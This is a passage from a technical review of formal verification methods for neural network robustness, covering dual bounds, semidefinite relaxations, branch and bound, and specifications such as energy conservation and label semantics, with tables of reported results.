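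Duality tightens the IBP bound but does not always make it exact. Suppose two units both receive the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. IBP gives an upper bound of 1, because it lets the first unit reach 1 while the second is 0. The best multipliers, (−0.5, 0.5), lower this to 0.5. They make both units use the same x, but no multipliers can remove the remaining error, because at x = 0 the first unit's triangle relaxation still allows an output of 0.5 while the second's allows 0.

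### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Because of this equivalence, Dvijotham and colleagues tested mainly networks with smooth sigmoid and tanh activations, which the linear programme didn't cover. They gave each method 300 seconds per pair of test image and wrong label. They also ran an optimisation-based attack for comparison.

For changes of up to about two pixel steps (ε ≈ 2/255), the verified error nearly matched the attack's success rate. A competing method based on semidefinite programming gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. For larger changes, the gap between the verified error and the attack's success rate widened. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledged that other methods did better at ε = 0.1, about 26 pixel steps, on networks trained to suit those methods' bounds.

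They also applied the method to adversarially trained networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, they obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds, though they called the model's quality "rather poor". The method's advantage was that it worked regardless of how a network was trained.

For some very simple networks, Dvijotham and colleagues could also find the exact worst case. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, when the change to the image, measured as straight-line distance, is small enough. Under these conditions, an attack that repeatedly moves to the edge of the allowed region in the direction of steepest increase provably converges to the true maximum. They said that these assumptions exclude most practical cases.

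### A second network that predicts the multipliers

A search that takes minutes per image is too slow to run inside a training loop. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (May 2018), Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues proposed training a second network to predict good multipliers directly. This verifier network takes the classifier's internal values and the correct label and outputs a multiplier for every equation. Training adjusts both networks together. The verifier learns to lower the upper bound, and the classifier learns to be accurate and easier to verify.

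A learned network can safely predict the multipliers because any multipliers give a valid bound. A bad prediction only makes the bound looser. Wong and Kolter's earlier certified-training method used a different dual, whose variables must satisfy constraints that an approximate prediction could break.

The results were better than Wong and Kolter's on both datasets where a comparison was possible:

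| Data and ε | Method | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Learned verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Learned verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Learned verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

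Training was also faster. On MNIST, the new method matched Wong and Kolter's result in 6 minutes, while theirs took 5 hours, and it reached its own best result in 20 minutes. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speed-up at about 25 times after allowing for their better graphics processor.

The most important experiment compared different verifier networks. One version output zero for every multiplier, which makes the bound identical to IBP. Training in these runs minimised only the verified bound, without optimising for ordinary accuracy.

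| Data and ε | Verified error, zero multipliers | Verified error, best learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 45.92% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% |

Learned multipliers always helped, but by less than 1.5 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier had evidently adapted to the crude bound. Five months later, the group's IBP paper dropped the second network and used the saved computation for larger classifiers and better tuning.

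The same study also showed that verification depends heavily on how a network is trained. For the MNIST classifier trained with a learned verifier, 15 milliseconds per image was enough to get nearly the best possible bound. For adversarially trained convolutional networks, the researchers couldn't get any useful bound, so they had to make the comparison on smaller, simpler networks.

### Lagrangian decomposition

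Duality remained useful for checking finished networks, which can no longer be trained to suit the bound. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues at Oxford and DeepMind looked for a dual that reaches a good bound in fewer steps (*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, 2020).

The 2018 method separates all the equations from one another. Bunel and colleagues instead kept each layer of ReLUs, in its triangle form, together with the weighted sums that follow it. Neighbouring groups share some values, so each group gets its own copy of them, and the multipliers penalise any difference between the copies. This needs one set of multipliers per hidden layer instead of two. Each group is still easy to solve, since for an undecided ReLU the best point is always one of the triangle's three corners.

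Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, their bound is at least as tight as the 2018 bound when both use the same multipliers. Both searches solve the same relaxed problem and reach the same value if run to the end, so the newer method improves the bound only when the search stops early.

The first comparison of bounds used a small CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at ε = 8/255 and tested at 12/255. With the same average computing time, the new dual gave consistently better bounds than the old one. A second solver for the same problem, called proximal, gave even better bounds on average. Both solvers came close to the exact optimum, which the commercial solver Gurobi took far longer to find.

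They then used the bounds inside branch and bound, a method that can eventually settle every case. It picks an undecided ReLU, creates one subproblem with the unit on and another with it off, and calculates a bound for each. If a bound proves the property, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise the method splits another ReLU. The table shows average times on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property.

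| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s (10.6% timed out) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
| 2018 dual | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, proximal solver | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

The 2018 dual already provided most of the advantage over Gurobi. Both dual methods ran on a GPU and handled 200 to 300 subproblems at once, while Gurobi solved them one at a time on a single CPU. Bunel and colleagues considered this difference fair to include in the comparison, since the dual calculations resemble a neural network's normal operations and suit the same hardware. The decomposition saved a further 14% to 24%. A follow-up, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), built on the same two solvers.

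### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, some derived from duality and others from passing shapes through the network. Each new one usually gave a tighter bound than the last, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that further improvements of this kind would not bring the bounds close to the true values.

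Most of these methods belong to one family. Each replaces a network's activation functions, one layer at a time, with a convex region that contains the function's graph. No method in the family can give a tighter bound than the one that uses the smallest such region for every layer. For a ReLU, that region is a triangle.

Salman and colleagues proved that the 2018 dual has the same limit. It had looked like a possible exception because it starts from the original problem and does not use the triangle relaxation. Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown that the limit holds for ReLUs, and the new proof extended the result to sigmoid, tanh, some forms of max-pooling and other common functions.

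The theorem doesn't give the gap between the limit and the true value, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They solved a separate linear programme for the limits of every hidden unit, which gave the tightest bound the family allows. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for an MNIST network with just two hidden layers of 100 units. An exact solver had up to an hour per problem, and where it didn't finish, the true error is known only as a range.

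| Training | ε | True error | Verified error, best possible in the family | Verified error, Wong and Kolter's fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best relaxation could not prove 61.59% of images robust, although at most 34.37% were vulnerable. At least 27 percentage points of the verified error therefore came from the proof method, not the network. The enormous extra computation had closed only a small part of this gap.

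Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius that each method could certify for each of ten images per dataset. On MNIST, in networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples only at radii 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

The barrier matters much less for certified training. In the last row of the table, the gap is under three points because training shaped the network to suit this kind of bound, much as IBP training does. But someone verifying an existing network can't rely on this.

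### Ways past the barrier

The family treats each ReLU as a function of a single number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) also takes the separate inputs into account.

Suppose a ReLU receives x₁ + x₂, and both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The sum lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle is the same as before. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the sum is 0 and the triangle allows an output of 0.5. But this point is a corner of the input box, not an average of other permitted points, so a convex region doesn't need to include any output there except the true one, 0. The tighter relaxation adds the inequality y ≤ x₂ + 0.5, which limits the output at this corner to 0.

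The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a quick way to identify the one that the current solution violates most, so a solver can add inequalities only as needed. They tested this on the first 1,000 images of each test set, leaving out any that the network misclassified. The last column gives the number of images for which a PGD-style attack found no adversarial example, which is an upper limit on how many images any verifier could prove robust.

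| Network and ε | Triangle linear programme | With the new inequalities | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 units, 0.026 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 units, 0.015 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

On the first network, the number of verified images more than doubled, while the average time per image rose from 51 to 137 seconds. A faster version, using only one carefully chosen inequality per unit, verified 279 images at 9 seconds each. It verified more images than the full triangle programme, in less time, on every network tested except the large convolutional one. On the first network, about half the images that the attack failed on still had no proof.

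This approach can't help with the twin units in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because each has only one input and the triangle is already the best region for it alone. A verifier has to consider the two together. A method called kPoly relaxes small groups of units in the same layer jointly, and verified about as many images as the new inequalities did. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, returned to Lagrangian decomposition, replacing its boxes with zonotopes, symmetric shapes with slanted sides that can represent how units vary together. For the twin units, a box contains a full square of possible input pairs, while a zonotope can be just the diagonal where the inputs are equal. Jordan and colleagues reported tighter bounds than linear programming in less time.

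Branch and bound also solves the twin-unit example, since the triangle programme gives exactly 0 once the first unit is fixed as on or off. However, a large network may need many splits. In 2020 the DeepMind group instead used semidefinite relaxations, which also capture how pairs of units vary together.

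## Can an ordinary network be verified after training?

A network trained with IBP is easy to verify because training adapts it to the proof method. Most developers train for accuracy instead, often with pipelines they can't easily change. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) studied "verification-agnostic" networks, which are trained without regard to how they will be verified.

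They also wanted to verify such networks because adversarial training produces networks that resist attack but are often hard to verify. Another reason was that some specifications contain their own network, such as a generative model that defines which lighting changes count as natural. A verifier has to handle that network too, even if the classifier was trained with verification in mind.

Linear relaxations can fail almost completely when used to verify an ordinary network after training. One adversarially trained MNIST classifier kept 95.2% accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 0.1, but the triangle linear programme verified only 0.4% of the images. Dathathri and colleagues verified 87.8% with a semidefinite relaxation.

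### Keeping track of products

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang had introduced this relaxation for ReLU networks in 2018, and all three also worked on the 2020 paper. It starts by describing the ReLU without a bend. If z is the input and y the output, then y = ReLU(z) means the same as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. These conditions are exact, but they contain the products y² and yz, which a linear programme can't include.

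A small example shows what the products add. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One unit receives z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the other receives z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the network adds their outputs, y₁ + y₂. The true maximum of this sum is 2. IBP gives an upper bound of 4, since each unit alone can reach 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it allows each unit an output of 1.5.

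A tighter bound follows from the fact that squares are never negative. Since y² = yz, the square of y − z/2 is z²/4. For any positive number t, expanding (y − z/2 − t)² ≥ 0 therefore gives

y ≤ z/2 + z²/(8t) + t/2.

Adding this inequality for both units gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (z₁² + z₂²)/(8t) + t.

Here z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The products x₁x₂ cancel, so z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4. The bound becomes 1 + 1/(2t) + t, and t = 0.7 brings it down to about 2.41. The sum of squares shows that the two units' inputs can't both be large, which is the information the triangles lose.

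A semidefinite programme searches for the best argument of this kind automatically. It treats every product of two values in the network as a separate unknown, arranges these unknowns in a matrix X, and requires X to be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀXv is at least zero for every list of numbers v. Products of actual network values always satisfy this, because vᵀXv is then the square of a weighted sum. Some matrices that no network values could produce satisfy it too, so the method is still a relaxation.

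It doesn't always improve on the triangle. For the twin units in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the basic version also gives 0.5. Adding y₁(y₂ − x) ≥ 0 and the same inequality with the units swapped makes the answer exact, but a large network has a huge number of such pairs.

The main obstacle was computing power. Standard semidefinite solvers use interior-point methods, whose memory use grows as the fourth power of the number of units in the network and whose running time grows as the sixth. Doubling the number of units multiplies the memory by 16 and the time by 64. Dathathri and colleagues estimated that a network with 10,000 units would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

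### When the relaxation is exact

The group had first tried to get around this in 2019. *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, gave a faster solver and a condition under which the semidefinite bound equals the true maximum. Roughly, the condition is that the worst input lies well inside a region where the network is linear.

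For a network with one hidden layer, a simple form of the condition is

|gᵢ| / ε ≥ σ² × the largest value of max(cⱼ, 0) / (2sⱼ), for every input i.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the specification with respect to input i at the worst point, and sⱼ is how far hidden unit j is from switching on or off there. The number cⱼ is the unit's weight in the specification, and σ is the most that the layer's weights can stretch an input. The condition is easier to meet when the slopes are steep, the units are far from switching and the radius is small. If no unit has a positive weight, every local maximum is a global one and the condition always holds.

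The two-unit example fails the condition. At x₁ = 1, the output is 2 for every value of x₂, so the slope for x₂ is zero. At either end of x₂'s range, one of the units is at its switching point. This failure is consistent with the gap between 2.41 and 2.

If an attack finds a local maximum that meets the condition, that point is provably the worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues proved a similar result for deeper networks, with a condition for each layer. They expected these conditions to hold more often for adversarially trained networks, since earlier research had found that adversarial training makes networks more linear around their inputs. However, their main experiments measured verified error, not how often the conditions held.

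Their solver replaced the semidefinite requirement with diagonal dominance, which requires each number on the matrix's diagonal to be at least as large as the combined size of the others in its row. This is easy to enforce but stricter than necessary, so the bound is looser. On one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the linear relaxation verified 22% of images and the new solver verified 33%. An interior-point solver verified about 80%, but took 8,100 seconds per image on average, compared with 130 for the new solver. The new solver could handle CIFAR-10 networks with 47,000 hidden units, where it verified about six percentage points more than the linear relaxation.

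### A solver that fits in memory

The 2020 solver kept the full semidefinite relaxation and changed how to compute its bound. As in the group's 2018 dual, a multiplier sets a price for breaking each constraint. With every value in the network rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise becomes

c(λ) + ½ x̃ᵀM(λ)x̃.

Here λ is the list of multipliers and c(λ) is a constant. The list x̃ contains a 1 followed by all N values in the network, and M(λ) is a matrix of coefficients. Maximising this expression exactly is still hard, but an eigenvalue gives a bound.

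The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is the lowest value of vᵀAv for any v of length 1. Dathathri and colleagues introduced another list of non-negative multipliers, κ, and set A = diag(κ) − M(λ), where diag(κ) is a matrix with κ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

x̃ᵀMx̃ = Σκᵢx̃ᵢ² − x̃ᵀAx̃.

No x̃ᵢ² exceeds 1, so the first term is at most Σκᵢ. The squared length of x̃ is at most N + 1. If the smallest eigenvalue of A is −μ, the second term can therefore add at most (N + 1)μ, which gives

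worst case ≤ c(λ) + ½[Σκᵢ + (N + 1)μ],

with μ set to 0 if A has no negative eigenvalue. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. It works as follows:

1. Calculate limits for every unit with a fast method such as CROWN.
2. Find the eigenvector of A that belongs to its smallest eigenvalue.
3. Use it to work out how each multiplier affects the bound, and adjust the multipliers to lower the bound.
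4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 60,000 times for the convolutional MNIST networks and 150,000 times for those on CIFAR-10.
5. Calculate the smallest eigenvalue exactly and report the resulting bound.

The memory saving comes from step 2. The Lanczos algorithm, a standard method from 1950, finds the eigenvector using only products of A with a vector. Each product takes a few forward and backward passes through the network, so the solver never has to store A, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of units.

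Lanczos gives only an approximate eigenvalue. If its estimate of μ is too small, the bound may be too low and the certificate false, so the last step is exact. On one CIFAR-10 network, the approximate and exact bounds differed by 0.14 on average, which was small but not negligible compared with the average gap of 0.60 between the verified bound and the attack's result.

The exact calculation took about five minutes, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. It also needs the whole matrix, which takes up about 800 megabytes for 10,000 units at eight bytes per number. The full certificate therefore doesn't scale linearly, even though the search does. Dathathri and colleagues noted that even one exact calculation may be infeasible for larger models, and suggested using known high-confidence limits on the Lanczos error instead.

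### How much the solver proved

The main experiments used 500 test images per network. The smaller convolutional network had about 10,000 units and 200,000 weights, and the larger had 20,000 units and 2 million weights. The fully connected networks had about 1,000 units. "Mixed" training averages the ordinary and adversarial losses.

| Network and training | Data and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified, linear programme | Verified, semidefinite |
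|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | MNIST, 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| Smaller convolutional, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| Smaller convolutional, mixed | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| Same, trained at 4.4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 26.8% | 47.8% |
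| Larger convolutional, adversarial | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |
| Same, trained at 4.4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 20.4% | 46.0% |

All but one of these networks had some adversarial training. The method removes the need to train for a particular verifier, but the network must still be robust.

Training at a larger radius made the networks easier to verify with either method but lowered their clean accuracy. At ε = 2/255, the best result here was 47.8%, close to the 50.0% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with IBP training and an exact solver. At 8/255, the solver verified only 18.0% for an adversarially trained network, compared with about 32% for IBP training.

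The solver lost little precision. On ten MNIST images where an interior-point solver could find the exact semidefinite bound, the new bound was 0.10 looser on average. The exact bound was an average of 0.80 from the attack's result, so most of the gap between the new bound and the attack's result came from the relaxation or from the attack missing the worst case. Replacing interval limits on the hidden units with CROWN's tighter limits raised verified accuracy from 83% to 91% for the adversarially trained, fully connected network.

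Checking one image against one wrong category took up to 3 hours on a graphics processor for a convolutional network, though most checks finished sooner. For a fully connected network, each check took at most about 15 minutes.

Network size remained the main problem. On CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy was 13 percentage points for the smaller network with mixed training and 31 points for the larger adversarially trained one. Dathathri and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the gap widened as networks grew. Memory use no longer ruled out verifying larger networks, but they concluded that useful guarantees would need a better relaxation or a better way of solving it. They thought the method might already suit small safety-critical models, such as controllers that run on embedded systems.

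### Branch and bound on the same networks

A faster approach overtook the solver within a year. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) returned to branch and bound, which treats a ReLU's on and off cases separately. It bounded each case with CROWN, which works backwards from the output to get a linear function of the input.

Plain CROWN can't make full use of a split. Suppose two inputs, x and y, lie between −1 and 1, and a split has established that x − y ≥ 0. If CROWN ignores this, its upper bound on y − x is 2. β-CROWN adds β(x − y) to y − x. The added term can't be negative in this case, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on y − x. With β = 1 the terms cancel and the bound is 0. Each split gets its own β, and any non-negative value gives a valid bound. β-CROWN adjusts the β values with a few gradient steps and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

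Wang and colleagues tested seven of the networks from the 2020 paper on 200 images each. The table shows five of them, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | CROWN alone | Semidefinite (2020) | β-CROWN | Upper limit from PGD | Time per image, β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller, adversarial | 1.0% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 21 s |
| CIFAR-10, smaller, mixed | 23.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 53.0% | 50 s |
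| Same, trained at 4.4/255 | 38.0% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 6 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 32 s |
| Same, trained at 4.4/255 | 43.5% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% | 12 s |

The semidefinite figures come from the 2020 paper, which used a different number of test images, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance. The differences for the MNIST network and the larger CIFAR-10 network are too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods' bounds on 100 images for each of two networks, and β-CROWN's bound was tighter every time. β-CROWN took 3 minutes per bound, while the semidefinite solver averaged 178 minutes. They estimated that verifying 200 images with the semidefinite method would take about 5,400 hours on one graphics processor.

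The convex relaxation barrier still limits β-CROWN on any single case. β-CROWN overcomes this limit by solving a very large number of cases quickly, whereas the semidefinite solver takes hours to compute one tight bound for the whole problem.

The comparison also makes the 2020 improvement over linear methods look smaller on CIFAR-10. Plain CROWN verified 21.5% of images for the larger adversarially trained network, while the 2020 paper reported 2.2% for its linear programme. With the same limits on the hidden units, a linear programme can't do worse than CROWN, so the 2020 baseline probably used looser limits. But on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, CROWN also verified almost no images.

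### Semidefinite methods in 2025 and 2026

Branch and bound has remained the leading approach. The 2021 version guaranteed an eventual answer only for ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues said all such verifiers were limited to models far below ImageNet scale. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other activation functions and to small vision transformers. Smooth functions have no natural point to split at, so Shi, Jin and colleagues calculated good splitting points in advance and stored them in a table. On one network with sine activations, the share of verified instances rose from 4% to 60%. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's main verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

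Researchers still work on semidefinite relaxations, partly to understand when they are exact. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) gave new conditions under which DeepSDP, another semidefinite formulation, is exact. Standard interior-point solvers need a lot of memory, and they also need a solution to exist strictly inside the permitted set. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses cases where no such solution exists.

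*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) targets large datasets with many categories, where ruling out every wrong category for each image adds substantially to the computation. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) aims to combine the tight bounds of semidefinite programming with the speed of bound propagation. The second approach is probably more promising, since the 2021 results suggest that a tight bound is of limited use if a verifier could split the problem thousands of times in the time needed to compute it.

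## What can be verified besides resistance to small image changes?

Most of the guarantees so far are that a classifier's label won't change if no pixel changes by more than ε. Kohli and colleagues regarded these pixel changes as a testbed, and the group tried to extend verification to other conditions on the outputs and other sets of inputs. The output conditions concerned energy, sums and the meaning of labels. The inputs included some that a radius around an image can't describe, such as misspelt or shortened sentences. All of this work used small networks.

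### Combining many simple checks

Some complicated questions reduce to a series of linear ones. In their 2018 paper on duality, Dvijotham and colleagues used data from 10,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They trained a classifier to predict whether a repository would reach more than 40 commits (saved changes) within 250 days. Its inputs included the days left and the progress towards 40. Ideally, the classifier would not keep switching between yes and no as it made new predictions from changing inputs.

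Dvijotham and colleagues asked how many switches an attacker could cause by altering the inputs by up to 3% each day. They used the dual bound to find which answers the attacker might be able to produce each day, then dynamic programming to find the sequence with the most switches. Suppose both answers are possible on days 1 and 3, only "no" on day 2 and only "yes" on day 4. The sequence can then have at most two switches, as in yes, no, yes, yes. The count is an upper limit because the dual bound includes every answer an attack can produce and may include some that no attack can. On average across 100 new repositories, predictions were easiest to change early on, when the classifier had little information.

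The same paper considered an attacker who wants to corrupt the sum of two handwritten digits and can divide a fixed budget of pixel changes between the two images. For an adversarially trained sigmoid network, the proven limit on the error was close to the largest error an attack achieved. However, the published comparison covers only one randomly chosen pair of images.

### Convex-relaxable specifications

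The linear form cᵀz + d ≤ 0 can't express a condition on probabilities or squares. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, allowed any condition

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every input x in the set, where y is the network's output,

as long as it is "convex-relaxable". This means that a fast procedure can find a convex region containing every combination (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y), where x is in the input set and y lies within limits already calculated for the output. The verifier replaces each ReLU with its triangle and finds the largest z in the region. If that maximum is below zero, the specification holds. The specification is relaxed much like another layer of the network, except that F can combine many outputs at once, whereas a ReLU depends on a single number.

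Qin and colleagues tried this on three conditions. For each one, they trained two networks, A and B, with similar test accuracy, but A was more consistent with the condition.

**The meaning of labels.** Confusing a dog with a cat is usually less serious than confusing a tree with a car. Let dⱼ be the distance in meaning between category j and the correct one. The condition is that the expected distance stays below a threshold τ:

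Σⱼ P(j|x) dⱼ ≤ τ, where P(j|x) = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ).

Multiplying through by the denominator gives Σⱼ (dⱼ − τ) exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0, where only the exponentials are nonlinear. The relaxation allows every value between the exponential curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. At a score of 0, the exponential is 1, but the relaxation allows values up to 1.54 if the score can range from −1 to 1, and up to only 1.005 if it can range from −0.1 to 0.1.

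The distances for CIFAR-10 came from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Any two vehicles or any two animals are at most 0.22 apart, while a vehicle and an animal are at least 0.26 apart, so Qin and colleagues set τ to 0.23. They verified the condition for 93.5% of test images on network A and 84.3% on network B. For network A, at radii up to 6/255, attacks and proofs left less than 0.9% of images undecided.

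These figures are high partly because the condition is lenient. The distance between "cat" and "ship" is 0.28, so a network could rate a picture of a cat as 82% likely to be a ship and 18% likely to be a cat and still pass (0.82 × 0.28 = 0.2296). Network A met the ordinary requirement, that the label never changes, on only 24.61% of images at 8/255.

Qin and colleagues mapped the networks' predictions on a plane through three vehicle images to see what the difference between A and B meant in practice. A network can label parts of this plane bird, cat or frog, even though all three images show vehicles. Network A's map was more consistent in meaning than B's.

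**Energy.** The second pair of networks predicted how a swinging pendulum would move over the next tenth of a second. With mass m, length l, height h, angular velocity ω and gravitational acceleration g, a pendulum's energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω².

This pendulum has friction, so the predicted state must never have more energy than the current one. This condition contains squares, which the verifier relaxes as it does exponentials. For example, if ω lies between 1 and 3, the relaxation allows ω² to be anything from 4 to 5 when ω is 2. For products of different variables, Qin and colleagues used a matrix like the one in the semidefinite solver.

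Only three numbers describe the pendulum's state, so they could also check a fine grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of test states, while the relaxation proved the condition for 70.00% and was about ten times faster. At 0.06, the reported gap between the two methods was 22.05 percentage points, and elsewhere the paper reports that the relaxation verified 64.16% of states for network A. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply that the grid search passed about 86% of states at 0.06, more than at 0.02, and a larger radius can't make more states pass.

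At 0.06, the verified share was 64.16% for network A and 34.53% for network B. But B had the lower test error for a single step, 0.054 compared with 0.072, so a developer who looked only at test error would have chosen B. When Qin and colleagues fed each network's predictions back into it for 200 steps, A's predictions followed the real pendulum closely and came to rest, while B's predictions kept swinging.

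This is good evidence that a relevant specification can reveal a fault that average error does not show. But the evidence comes from one trajectory, and A's training included a penalty for gaining energy. The condition is also one-sided, because a network that predicted that the pendulum would stop abruptly at its lowest point would satisfy it.

**Sums of digits.** Suppose an accounting system adds up handwritten numbers. Mistakes matter only if they change the total, so reading a 3 as a 4 and a 7 as a 6 does no harm. If iₙ is the correct value of digit n and jₙ the value the network assigns, the expected error in the total is

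Σ |Σₙ (jₙ − iₙ)| Πₙ P(jₙ|xₙ),

where the outer sum covers every possible combination of readings. Qin and colleagues required this to be at most 1 for a pair of digits.

In the main text, the gap between attack and proof is below 1.5 percentage points at 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. An appendix that describes the same network gives 4.2 and 19.9 points. It also shows the gap at 2/255 rising from 4.2 points for pairs of digits to 14.1 for three digits and 26.1 for four. Qin and colleagues suspected that the products of probabilities made the relaxation loose. Even on unaltered images, only 72.6% of pairs and 53.3% of groups of four met the condition.

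In all three cases, verification depended on networks that were suited to it. The image classifiers were trained with Wong and Kolter's method for certified training, and the pendulum networks had only 120 parameters. The largest classifier had 860,000 parameters and took 3 to 10 seconds per image to verify.

### Requiring a network to be unsure

Another specification in the same paper limits a network's confidence. Entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probabilities, and is zero when one category gets 100%. Qin and colleagues required it to stay above 0.1, which roughly means that no digit may get a probability above 99%. On a small MNIST classifier, the gap between attack and proof was 19.9 percentage points at 2/255 and close to 44 at 6/255, much wider than for the specification on the meaning of labels. The entropy formula multiplies each score by its exponential, so the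 verifier has to relax the exponentials and then their products with the scores.

In 2021 Berrada and other members of the group generalised the dual method to probabilistic specifications in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. One such specification requires a network to remain uncertain about inputs unlike its training data.

### Typos and synonyms

Text needs a different kind of input set because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to k substitutions per sentence and required the classifier's answer to stay the same. Each substitution replaced a word with a synonym from a database in some tests, and a character with a neighbouring one on an American keyboard in others.

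A network represents each word or character as a list of numbers, its embedding. IBP could start from a box around all the permitted embeddings, but that box would also contain sentences in which every word had changed at once. Huang and colleagues instead used a simplex, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each basic change:

1. Write x₀ for the original sentence and p₁, p₂ and so on for every sentence with exactly one substitution.
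2. Move each of these k times as far from the original, to x₀ + k(pₘ − x₀).
3. Take the smallest convex shape that contains x₀ and all the moved points.

This shape contains every sentence with up to k substitutions in different places. For example, a sentence with two substitutions is x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + (p₂ − x₀), which is halfway between x₀ + 2(p₁ − x₀) and x₀ + 2(p₂ − x₀).

The verifier calculates limits for the first layer by passing each corner of the simplex through it and recording the lowest and highest value of each unit. It then uses ordinary IBP for the remaining layers. Suppose a unit adds up contributions from ten words, and any substitution can raise its value by at most 1. If two substitutions are allowed, the simplex gives the correct maximum rise of 2, while the box gives 10.

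Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on SST, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and on AG News, which has four news topics. They attacked the networks with HotFlip, which uses the gradients of the loss to choose substitutions. Because a sentence has a finite number of permitted versions, they could also test every one to find the true robust accuracy. Each cell shows clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and accuracy under exhaustive search, in percent.

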